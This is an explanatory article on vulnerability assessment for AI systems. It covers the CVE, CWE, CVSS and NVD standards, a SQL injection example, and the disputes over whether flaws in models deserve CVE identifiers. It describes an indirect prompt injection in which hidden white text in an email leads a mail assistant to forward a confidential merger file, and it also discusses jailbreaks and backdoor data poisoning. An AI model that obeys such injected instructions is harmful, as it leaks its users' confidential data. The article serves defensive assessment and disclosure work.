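# Vulnerability assessment frameworks for AI systems

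## What a vulnerability assessment does and the software standards behind it

A vulnerability assessment is a systematic search of a computer system for flaws that an attacker could use. Assessors name each flaw, check whether an attack on it works, judge how much damage it would allow and recommend a remedy. The official US definition also includes checking whether existing safeguards are adequate and whether new ones work once they are in place. It appears in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for US federal agencies.

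Security specialists developed vulnerability assessment for ordinary software, where flaws usually come from programmers' mistakes. They now apply it to foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and reuse in many applications. The main kind is the large language model (LLM), which processes and generates text. Specialists also assess agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools.

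### The steps of an assessment

An assessment has six steps, but assessors often return to an earlier one when a successful attack exposes a part of the system they had not seen.

1. Define the system. The assessors and the owner agree on what is in scope, which assets need protection, who might attack them and which safeguards already exist.
2. Find weaknesses. Assessors read documentation, logs and configuration files, and run scanners that list the services on a machine and look for known flaws in them.
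3. Classify the findings. Matching a flaw to a type in a shared catalogue leads to known remedies and lets other teams recognise the same problem.
4. Test them. A scanner's report may be a false alarm, so assessors try the attack themselves, for instance in a penetration test, which imitates a real intruder.
5. Score them. A rating of how much harm each flaw allows helps the owner decide what to deal with first.
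6. Treat them. The owner repairs the flaw, limits the damage it could do or knowingly accepts it, and the assessors check the result.

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) divides an assessment into planning, execution and post-execution. NIST advises combining techniques, since none gives a complete picture alone. Because testing can disrupt the system under test, it also suggests working outside business hours and on duplicates of live systems. After testing, assessors look for root causes, including flaws in an organisation's procedures, because repairing individual programs does not prevent the same mistake from appearing in others.

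The result of a vulnerability assessment feeds into a broader risk assessment. NIST defines a risk assessment as combining analyses of vulnerabilities and threats, and taking into account the safeguards an organisation has or plans to have.

### SQL injection and the basic vocabulary

Programs use the language SQL to request records from a database. Imagine an accounting website on which a customer, Ana, searches for her own invoices by title. The website's code pastes her search term into a ready-made command:

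```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = 'ana' AND title = 'march'
```

Suppose Ana types `march' OR 'a'='a` into the search box. The quotation mark after "march" ends the title early, and the database treats the rest of her text as part of the command:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = 'ana' AND title = 'march' OR 'a'='a'
```

Because 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, and Ana receives every customer's invoices. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, gives a similar example in *CWE-89*, its catalogue entry for this type of flaw. A slightly longer string can add a command that deletes all the records if the database accepts several commands at once.

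The weakness here is a type of flaw in which a program builds a command from outside text without neutralising the characters that have a meaning in SQL. The vulnerability is an instance of that weakness in one product that lets someone violate the product's security, for example in the invoice search in version 2.3 of the accounting software. Ana's string is the exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. A threat is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, such as a nosy customer or a criminal group that scans the web for vulnerable sites.

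Severity is how bad a vulnerability is in itself. Risk also depends on how likely someone is to exploit it and what is at stake in a particular deployment. The vulnerability in version 2.3 is equally severe wherever that version runs, but the risk is far greater on a public website that stores medical bills than on a test machine with invented customers.

Official usage varies. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* defines the term as a weakness that a threat source could exploit, which does not distinguish a type of flaw from its individual instances. The distinction matters because one exploit can work against many separate vulnerabilities. According to MITRE, attackers in 2008 used a single SQL injection string to compromise a large number of web servers running many different programs.

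SQL injection also has an unusually clean remedy, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a fixed command with a placeholder and supplies Ana's text separately as the value. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats a quotation mark in the value as an ordinary character. MITRE rates the alternatives lower. Lists of forbidden characters have loopholes, and a filter that strips apostrophes stores names such as O'Reilly incorrectly. As a second line of defence, MITRE recommends giving the program only the database privileges it needs, which limits what a successful attack can reach.

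### How one flaw passes through the standards

If a researcher discovers the invoice flaw and reports it to the software's supplier, five public resources help others learn about it and act on it.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier and a record, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE launched the programme in 1999 with federal sponsorship, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program*. More than 460 organisations, many of them software suppliers, are authorised to assign identifiers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already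 public and that organisation declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a coordinating body decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another organisation to assign the identifier.

The CVE program depends on funding from one government. Its contract nearly lapsed in 2025, which caused alarm across the profession. CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry date, as Brumfield reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026).

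The record can then give the type of flaw as a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. A community of contributors develops this catalogue, CISA sponsors it, and an institute that MITRE operates manages it. MITRE's *About CWE* says the catalogue is meant to help prevent vulnerabilities, because developers who know which weaknesses lead to them can remove those weaknesses before release. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* distinguishes a CWE number, which identifies a type of flaw, from a CVE identifier, which is given to a specific flaw in a specific product.

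The vulnerability then receives a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the system and released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023 (Red Hat, *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release*, 2023). FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity, not risk.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), NIST's repository of software and hardware flaws, takes in every CVE record. For years, NIST's staff tried to add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to every record. They did so for nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind because submissions had risen by 263% since 2020. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to the records with the greatest potential for widespread impact, and it no longer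 routinely calculates its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the record has supplied one (NIST, 2026). The database may therefore contain only the supplier's score for the invoice flaw.

MITRE also runs ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' goals, called tactics, and the techniques they use to pursue them. Its entries can involve flaws that CVE and CWE list, as Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues note in *Position* (2024). Ana's trick would appear there as one way to break into a system through an internet-facing application. Defenders use the catalogue to work out what an intruder would do next. MITRE ATLAS is its counterpart for AI.

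The distinction between severity and risk matters more as the number of recorded vulnerabilities grows. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted slightly fewer for 2026 and 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so a team that prioritizes by severity alone will spend most of its time on flaws that nobody attacks. Abdullahi argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) that priorities should also depend on evidence of exploitation, how exposed a machine is and what the business would lose.

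Faster discovery of vulnerabilities has also exposed the uneven quality of CVE records. In September 2026, CISA published a framework for improving them. It listed possible metrics, such as the share of records that need correction after publication, but set no targets or deadlines for them, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (2026).

### The parts of an AI system, and a mail assistant

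A company gives its staff an AI mail assistant that reads incoming email, searches internal documents, keeps a long-term memory and can send messages. The model at its centre is only one of several parts.

| Part | What it is | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The material from which the model learned | Text and code that the model's developer collected |
| Weights | The numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output | Files on the model provider's servers |
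| System prompt | Standing instructions that the application's builder places before each conversation | Instructions to help staff with their mail and keep company files confidential |
| Context window | The text that the model can process at one time | The system prompt, an employee's request, emails and search results, all in one sequence |
| Retrieval store | A collection from which software copies relevant passages into the context window | The company's internal documents |
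| Tools | Functions that ordinary software runs when the model's output requests them | Read mail, search documents, send a message |
| Memory | Notes that the application saves and copies into later sessions | An employee's contacts and preferences |

A stranger sends an employee an email. Below a harmless greeting, the email has a paragraph in white text on a white background, with instructions to find the confidential file on the planned merger and forward it to a given address. The employee does not see this paragraph and asks an AI assistant to summarise the new mail.

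The software copies the whole email, including the white text, into the context window. If the model follows the hidden paragraph, it outputs a request to search the documents, and the software runs the search and adds the file to the context window. The model then outputs a request to send a message with the file attached, and the software sends it. The employee still gets a summary of the morning's mail, which may be perfectly good. If the model has access to memory, the email could also cause it to save a note there that affects later sessions.

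This attack is an indirect prompt injection. A prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the instructions arrive in material the model reads rather than from the person using it. Jailbreaking is the use of input to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The model's own user is usually the one who does it. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data to make the model less accurate or to plant a behaviour in it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's full terminology for these kinds of attack.

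The terms from the invoice case also apply to this company's assistant. The weakness is the failure to separate instructions from data, the vulnerability is the presence of that weakness in the assistant, and the exploit is the stranger's email. In both cases, a system treats outside text as a command.

### Three assumptions that AI strains

The software standards were developed for flaws like the one in the invoice search, which have properties that make them easier to report. In a position paper, Bieringer and colleagues argue that existing reporting methods are "doomed to fail" for AI because its flaws largely lack these properties. They reason from known differences between the two fields and do not measure how the standards perform. Three of those differences matter most for an assessment.

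The standards assume that a flaw sits in identifiable code, such as the line that pastes Ana's text into the command. In the mail assistant, the mail reader, the search function and the sending function may each work as their programmers intended, while the harmful action comes from the model's weights combined with the text the model is processing. Bieringer and colleagues list polluted data, reused weights and faulty code as possible origins of an AI vulnerability, and add that it may be impossible to prove which one caused a given behaviour.

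That describes the model fairly but is too strong for the whole system. AI products contain plenty of ordinary code with ordinary bugs, and the same paper mentions a CVE record for TensorFlow, a machine learning library. Even in the mail assistant, an assessor can identify one decision that made the theft possible, which was to let the software send files to strangers without anyone's approval.

Another assumption is that a flaw reproduces reliably. Ana's string works every time against version 2.3, so the supplier can confirm her report in a minute. But most LLM applications pick each word partly at random, so the stranger's email might work on three attempts out of ten, then fail after a small change of wording or a model update. Bieringer and colleagues observe that the success of an attack on AI can vary from one query to the next, and that attackers have dozens or even hundreds of ways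 to compute a harmful input.

Confirmation is even harder because companies seldom share their models or data. The paper suggests identifying the mechanism behind an attack and demonstrating it on a public model, which works only if the mechanism is identified correctly. Some flaws in ordinary software are also erratic, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two operations. With LLMs, however, results normally vary between attempts, so a single demonstration is no longer enough. Testers need an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal.

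The last assumption is that a patch removes the flaw. A parameterised query permanently fixes the flaw in the invoice search. An LLM has no equally strict barrier between instructions and data, because it receives the system prompt, the employee's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text. Developers can train a model to prioritise the system prompt, but it will still sometimes follow injected instructions. Bieringer and colleagues describe an arms race in which researchers propose a defence and others look for inputs it doesn't cover.

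This upsets the established practices for disclosing and counting flaws. Researchers customarily keep a flaw secret for an agreed period while the supplier repairs it, but the purpose of the delay is unclear if no repair is coming. Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches for the next round of training. The CVE Program tells its numbering organisations to count two flaws separately if each can be fixed independently, a test that is hard to apply to a thousand variants of the stranger's email. The rules allow a flaw to receive a CVE identifier even if no fix exists, though people disagree about which AI flaws qualify.

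The dependable remedies for the mail assistant are therefore outside the model. The company could require an employee's approval before any message leaves with an attachment, or deny the assistant access to confidential files while it processes mail from strangers. Both apply the principle of least privilege, which MITRE recommends as a second line of defence against SQL injection. The model might still follow the hidden paragraph, but the file would not leave the company without a person's consent.

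## When a flaw in an AI system counts as a vulnerability

A researcher who discovers that an AI mail assistant forwards confidential files can request a CVE identifier, which gives everyone who runs the product a common name for the problem. The request succeeds only if the flaw counts as a vulnerability. This is usually clear for conventional software, such as an invoice search, but suppliers and researchers disagree about AI systems, mainly about whether a model itself can have a vulnerability or only the software around it can.

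### The CVE Program's definition and rules

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses" that attackers can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that they can read or alter what they should not, or stop the system from working. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Ana's search therefore violates the accounting website's policy even if no written rule forbids reading other customers' invoices.

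The organisations that assign identifiers apply this definition with the help of detailed rules, which separate obligations ("must") from recommendations ("should") and options ("may"). Several of them bear directly on AI:

- Organisations must not decide solely by the type of technology. AI is one of the listed examples.
- A way of getting past a detector should not count unless, for instance, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails.
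- Insecure default settings should count.
- General-purpose malicious code must not count, but a product that someone has modified to make it malicious may.
- Some products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If a secure way of using it exists, each product known to be vulnerable must get its own identifier. If none exists, a single identifier must cover them all.
- Products that were never publicly available should not get identifiers.
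- An organisation that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign one.

These rules leave a lot to judgement. If a supplier accepts that its product has a vulnerability, other organisations should agree, but a supplier's denial does not settle the matter. In one recent dispute, an organisation at first did not regard a reported flaw as a vulnerability, but another organisation eventually published a record for it. Some Board members said that such decisions can be ambiguous when the guidance does not clearly cover them, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026).

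### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues in detail against assigning CVE identifiers to models. The company makes AI chips and publishes both models and frameworks, the software that loads and runs models. It holds that the exploitable flaws are in this surrounding code, not in a static file of weights. Before giving a model an identifier, it would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the flaw is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects both answers to be no in almost all cases.

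The argument starts with the claim that a model under attack is working normally, because it applies its weights to any input it receives. NVIDIA compares this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses crafted queries to extract data one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed it the queries.

Under the CVE rules, it is a weak defence to say that a system works as designed, because insecure default settings also work as designed and can still count as vulnerabilities. The CVE Program even allows identifiers for cryptographic algorithms that became insecure only because computers got faster. NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition of a vulnerability mentions confidentiality, integrity and availability but leaves out the clause on security policy, which expressly covers behaviours.

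The database comparison also breaks down because databases give application developers parameterised queries, and models offer no equivalent. Developers can only limit what a model's output leads to. NVIDIA's position is therefore strong when other software carries out the harmful action, but weaker when the output itself is the harm, as when a model recites someone's medical record. The application can then restrict queries or filter text, though filters have loopholes.

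NVIDIA also argues that the flaws are common to all models. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it, extract its training data or fool it with crafted input, so an identifier for one model would only repeat what is true of every other model. Bieringer and colleagues agree that these weaknesses are generally independent of the model. But SQL injection is a common weakness too, and each product that contains it still gets an identifier, because customers need to know whether they run a vulnerable version.

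Models would need their own identifiers only if they differed in ways that matter to users, and some do. In November 2026 Amazon published a record for a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted programming environment with AI agents, that let crafted content cause an attacker's commands to run. The attack depended on agents that used specific models, such as DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3-coder-next. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a listing by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes the record. A team choosing a model could use that information. But Amazon filed the record against Kiro Web and fixed the problem there, without any action by customers. NVIDIA would also have put both the record and the fix at the level of the product.

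The CVE Program's rules contradict the last premise, that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". Under these rules, organisations should assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available, even for products whose suppliers have stopped issuing fixes. Users can respond to an unfixable flaw by adding safeguards or abandoning the product.

NVIDIA does have a point about record-keeping. A useful record identifies which versions are safe, but a retrained model may resist one wording of an attack and fail against another, so it is hard to say which version is fixed.

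NVIDIA allows one exception, a model with a deliberate backdoor. An attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a hidden mark that makes an image classifier choose the wrong label. The backdoored model is a specific file with a reproducible flaw, and anyone who has the file can delete it. Even for backdoored models, NVIDIA would often prefer checks on where data and models come from.

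The exception for backdoored models fits poorly with the claim that a model is not at fault when it performs normal inference, because a backdoored model also does exactly what its weights determine. It differs in that an outsider chose the behaviour against the developer's wishes. By that standard, a jailbreak of a model trained to refuse also departs from what the developer intended, so NVIDIA's argument has to depend on its other points, about whether the departure harms security and whether an identifier helps anyone respond.

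### The case for a different kind of record

Bieringer and colleagues agree with NVIDIA that nearly every model has the same potential weaknesses, but they reach a different conclusion. They argue that a reporting system should collect evidence of which weaknesses attackers exploit, and how, since catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS already list the weaknesses themselves. Testers need this evidence to decide which malicious inputs to try first, because the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited.

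Deciding whether a flaw in an AI system is a vulnerability requires details that a record of a software flaw can usually omit, such as the system's purpose and the attacker's method. An attack that makes a vision model confuse red and green is dangerous in a self-driving car but nearly harmless at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. A thief can copy a model by querying it repeatedly and training a second model on the answers, or by stealing the file from a server. Both methods leak the model, but only the first attacks the AI itself, and the remedies differ.

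Because attacks can succeed query by query, Bieringer and colleagues expect many more incidents than existing procedures can handle. They want reports to be quick to complete, and they suggest reusing documents developers already write, such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and limits. An independent third party would oversee the reporting system.

Recording only the flaws that attackers have exploited gives no warning before the first attack, whereas a CVE record can appear as soon as a researcher discloses a flaw. The proposal also depends on companies choosing to report attacks. Of the nine collections of AI incidents that Bieringer and colleagues compared, only three relied on direct submissions.

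*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) argues that existing vulnerability databases suit static flaws in code but have no way to record problems that come from training data or a model's behaviour. It proposes a separate database for AI vulnerabilities, with 15 fields per record, and a matching catalogue of AI weaknesses. It also proposes an "AI bill of materials", which lists a system's models, data and software dependencies.

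As an illustration, they complete one record for membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data was in a training set. The attacker trains imitation models on similar data, observes how their outputs differ between examples that were and were not in their training data, and looks for the same difference in the target's outputs. In the record, they name Google and Amazon cloud services, attribute the flaw to the services revealing a full set of prediction scores, and recommend three remedies. The services could return only the most probable answers or round the scores, or the developer could use differential privacy, which adds controlled noise during training so that no single person's data has much effect.

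The illustration partly supports NVIDIA's position. Returning fewer scores and rounding them change the service, and only differential privacy changes the model. The record also covers two companies' products, so it describes a type of attack more than an instance of a flaw. But it has space for the model's architecture and the origin of its data, which would help others judge whether their own systems are at risk.

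### The CVE AI Working Group

The CVE Program has tried to settle which AI flaws qualify as vulnerabilities through a working group. The group grew out of informal meetings, and in August 2024 the Board asked for a charter so that it could vote on creating the group (CVE Program, 2024). The group then asked its members in which specific cases they would assign an identifier, and the results were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2025).

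*No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, reports that the group suggested early on that whether a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability should depend on its result. An injection that merely gets past a detector would generally not qualify, but one that causes a familiar security problem, such as the exposure of personal data, could.

The group planned to review a first draft of an AI playbook in May 2025, along with a proposal for tags to mark AI-related records, according to the CVE Program (2025). On 1 October 2025 the Board discussed the draft, which covered prompt injection and flaws in loading model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves, a position close to NVIDIA's but less absolute. The Board also discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses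 and exploits, and whether the playbook would work better as a white paper or a blog post, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025).

The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook by early December 2026. Much of its recent work on AI concerns a different problem, the large number of vulnerabilities that AI discovers in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for a forum on that subject in July 2026, and participants listed deciding which findings qualify for a CVE among their new burdens (CVE Program, 2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial that sets conditions for leading AI companies that assign identifiers to flaws they find in other suppliers' products. The trial has no rules for flaws in the companies' own models, so organisations still have to interpret the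 general rules for those.

### Five hard cases

The table compares three approaches. The verdicts under the CVE rules are interpretations of the rules' text, because the CVE Program has issued no general ruling on these cases. The last column applies the proposals by Bieringer and colleagues and by Fazelnia and colleagues.

| Case | CVE rules | NVIDIA | Separate AI records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Usually no | No | Yes, perhaps in a batch |
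| Recited training data | Yes, if the data was private | No | Yes |
| Code that runs when a model file loads | Yes, for the loading software | Yes, for the framework | A CVE is enough |
| A backdoored model | Optional | Possibly | Yes, though the cause may be hard to prove |
| The mail assistant's forwarded file | Yes, if the product was publicly available | Yes, for the application | Yes, with details of the model and the attack |

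A jailbreak may produce instructions for making a weapon, which is harmful but does not expose private data, alter a record or stop a service. It would not count as a vulnerability under the rule on getting past detectors either, unless the supplier explicitly claims to block that kind of prompt. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations share such prompts in batches. The weakness catalogue that Fazelnia and colleagues propose already has a class for malicious inputs that bypass security checks.

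The approaches disagree most about models that recite training data. NVIDIA regards memorisation as a normal statistical property and expects the surrounding system to address it. Under the CVE rules, a model that reveals private data to strangers has harmed confidentiality, even if inference was normal. The CVE reading is more convincing because the person whose data leaks suffers the same harm whether or not the model was working normally. It would be harder to defend if the recited text were already on the public web. Bieringer and colleagues discuss a similar incident, in which a particular string made an LLM repeat sensitive training data. They propose reproducing the attack on a public model, which would let other companies test their own models.

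There is little dispute that a flaw counts as a vulnerability if it lets hidden code run when a program loads a model file. Developers often save models in a Python format called pickle, and opening a pickle file can execute commands hidden inside it. NVIDIA would assign a vulnerability identifier to the framework that loads the file, and it recommends converting the file to a safer format. The malicious file itself would not get an identifier if it contained only general-purpose malicious code.

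Whether a backdoored model counts as a vulnerability depends largely on its history. If an intruder altered a respected developer's model, it fits the CVE rule on products modified to be malicious, and an organisation may assign it an identifier. A model that was harmful when a criminal first published it looks more like ordinary malicious code. Bieringer and colleagues point out that even someone who finds a suspicious training example may be unable to show that it caused the model's behaviour. They recommend recording the exact version of any reused model so that other users can trace it.

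When the mail assistant forwards the file, it clearly breaches confidentiality. The model can be used securely, because the software can ask an employee before it sends anything, so each vulnerable assistant would need its own identifier and the model they share would not get one. If the company built the assistant only for its own staff, the rules recommend against assigning any identifier. Another company with the same design would then have no public record to learn from.

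### What a real record contains

In February 2025, GitLab, which runs a platform where programmers store code and track work, published the record CVE-2024-3303. It describes a flaw through which an attacker could use prompt injection to copy the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs. GitLab filed it under CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompts built in a way that keeps an LLM from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's instructions. The table compares the record, as CIRCL reproduces it, with the 15 fields that Fazelnia and colleagues propose.

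| Proposed field | Content of CVE-2024-3303 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2024-3303 |
| Model details | None |
| Weakness type | CWE-1427 |
| Root cause | Nothing beyond the weakness type |
| Impact | Theft of a private issue's contents |
| Severity | 6.4 out of 10, medium (CVSS 3.1) |
| Affected products | GitLab Enterprise Edition from 16.0 up to the fixed versions |
| Exploitability | Over a network, with a low-privilege account, high complexity and some action by another user |
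| Description | One sentence |
| Mitigation | Upgrade to 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 or later |
| References | Two pages, both marked as requiring permission |
| Report date | Identifier reserved 4 April 2024, record published 13 February 2025 |
| Reporter | A researcher known as joaxcar, through a bug bounty programme |
| Supplier | GitLab |
| Status | Published, with fixed versions available |

The record is useful to customers deciding what to do because it lists the vulnerable versions and the upgrades that remove the problem. Prompt injection can therefore fit the usual format when the supplier treats it as a flaw in an application.

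Another tester would learn very little from the record. It does not identify the model, the feature, where the attacker put the malicious text or how often the attack worked. It also does not explain whether GitLab changed the prompt, restricted the assistant's access or did something else. The two references might have included these details, but both require permission to open, although the CVE rules recommend at least one source that readers can open without registering.

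In its severity score, GitLab rated the effect on integrity as high, which means that an attacker could make serious unauthorised changes, but the description mentions only theft of information. CISA separately found no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack.

Some records give more detail about the model. One for Windsurf, a programming tool, gives the product's version and the model in use, SWE-1, and explains that the attacker hides instructions in a file name. But even the weakness type needs checking. CIRCL listed 32 records under CWE-1427 in early December 2026. One concerns IBM's operating system IBM i and describes an "unqualified library call" that lets a user gain elevated privileges. It doesn't mention a language model, so IBM probably chose the wrong number.

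The total may also be too low, because the guidance for CWE-1427 suggests that indirect prompt injection or jailbreaking may belong under a different weakness. Counting CWE-1427 records is therefore a poor way to measure how common prompt injection is.

### How many AI flaws reach the public record

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used language models to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: records unrelated to AI, ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain, and flaws that involve attacks on AI itself. The classifier followed an actor-critic pattern, in which one component generates an answer and another evaluates it. It then matched the flaws in the third group to NIST's taxonomy.

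About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Ordinary supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records (about 1,340), and attacks on AI made up 0.52% (about 670). Records of attacks on AI have become more common since 2024, but some categories in NIST's taxonomy remain underrepresented. The larger share of supply-chain flaws fits the working group's view that most problems are in the software around models. It could also arise if organisations seldom give identifiers to flaws in models, so we can't conclude from these records that such flaws are rare.

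The automated classification adds uncertainty. AI-related records are so scarce that even a small error rate among unrelated records would distort the result. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 126,000 unrelated records, it would add about 1,260 false cases. Public descriptions are often as brief as GitLab's single sentence, so a classifier has little information to use. Maugeri recommends adding full security advisories and other outside sources, and using more advanced language models.

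Many flaws may never get a CVE record because the supplier has no way to receive a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the standard files in which websites publish security contacts. They found that 96 vendors (36%) had no disclosure channel and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

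Vendors that did address AI were far more willing to accept some reports than others:

| Type of problem | Share in scope |
|---|---|
| Violations of traditional security goals | 91% |
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

The gap between prompt injection and jailbreaking resembles the working group's distinction between causing security harm and getting past a detector. But these percentages come from the small minority of policies that mention AI, so a few vendors could shift them noticeably.

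Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups. Forty-six, typically model providers, stated which AI reports they accept. Another 115, typically makers of generative AI applications, had a disclosure channel but did not mention AI. The remaining 103 rejected AI reports or had no channel. So a researcher who finds a flaw in something like the mail assistant is likely to face a supplier that has not said whether it wants the report.

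The researchers also linked 320 public AI incidents to vendors in the sample. Most concerned harmful or misleading content, which the policies tend to exclude because they concentrate on technical attacks. The policies may be right to exclude it, since a security team may be the wrong place to handle a misleading answer, but a company then needs another channel for such reports. The study covers written policies, so it cannot show how vendors treat the reports they receive.

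### What the National Vulnerability Database adds

A flaw with a CVE identifier may still be hard to match to the systems that contain it, because NIST has cut back on enriching records in the National Vulnerability Database with details such as product lists. Since April 2026, NIST has given priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that meets a federal definition of critical software (The Hacker News, 2026).

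AI is not one of NIST's priority categories for enrichment. A flaw in a popular library for loading models would qualify if federal agencies use that library. A flaw in a specialised library might qualify only after attackers had exploited the flaw. NIST labels the remaining records "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It has also moved its backlog of records published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, so older flaws in AI libraries may remain without details. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss high-impact flaws. Users can request enrichment by email, and staff will schedule it as resources allow.

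The loss of product lists may matter more than the loss of scores. According to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), a speaker at an October 2025 workshop reported that over 85% of the organisations that assign CVE identifiers provide full severity scores and weakness types, but that they lag in providing software identifiers. Scanners use software identifiers to match a flaw to the software on a machine, so without them a scanner may miss a vulnerable AI library whose flaw is on public record. The Program has introduced an optional format, the package URL, that suits open-source libraries because it identifies a package by the public repository that hosts it.

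Suppliers' own entries can also contain mistakes. In a 2025 record for Anypoint Code Builder, a programming tool with an AI component, Salesforce described all versions before 1.12.1 as vulnerable. But a machine-readable field in the same record stops at 1.11.6, so a scanner that relied on it would pass version 1.12.0 as safe. NIST's analysts might have caught the error while enriching the record, but they no longer routinely examine every record.

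In August 2026, NIST asked for proposals to modernise the National Vulnerability Database. In response, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* proposes four structural changes to the wider CVE system. For now, a team that depends on AI libraries cannot assume that a clean scan means there are no known flaws. It also needs to follow the security notices from each library's maintainers and compare them with the versions it has installed.

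## Dividing an AI system into parts to locate its weaknesses

Assessors need a map of the mail assistant's parts before they test it. If they test the assistant only as a whole, they can send it hostile emails and record what happens, but they will not learn where the failure begins or which team could fix it. No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security* describes the usual order of threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance how someone might attack a system. The team sets the system's boundaries, identifies the assets that need protection, traces how data flows between the parts, and then lists possible threats and vulnerabilities.

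Where a team draws the boundaries of an AI system affects which weaknesses it finds. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* covers attacks that interfere with a model's training or inference (the running of a trained model), or that exploit its inputs and outputs. It leaves out the theft of a model through a flaw in a network device because it assumes ordinary security measures are already in place. A team using this guide would therefore need another one to find network flaws that could expose the model to theft.

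Three recent frameworks divide AI systems in different ways. RAND, a US research non-profit, divides a system into components, while the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, divides it into layers. Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software, follows the system's lifecycle from data collection to incident response.

### RAND's map of components

RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) maps vulnerabilities by starting from the architecture instead of from known attacks. It works from training data and tokenisation, through the layers of the transformer (the design behind today's LLMs), to the interfaces through which people use the model. It identifies 31 classes of vulnerability, which are weaknesses in the sense of the CWE catalogue. Unlike ordinary software flaws, most of them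 come from the statistics of learning, the make-up of the data or trade-offs in training rather than from coding errors.

A developer trains an LLM by adjusting its weights until it predicts the next piece of text well across a huge collection. If an attacker edits web pages that the developer will collect to pair a rare phrase with a harmful response, training makes that response more probable after the phrase, as it would with any other pattern. Deleting the pages after training doesn't change the weights, and products built on the model can inherit the association.

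Training can also cause memorisation. When an unusual passage, such as an email signature with a phone number, appears many times in the data, the model can predict each word most reliably by memorising the whole passage. Someone who types the opening words may then get the rest.

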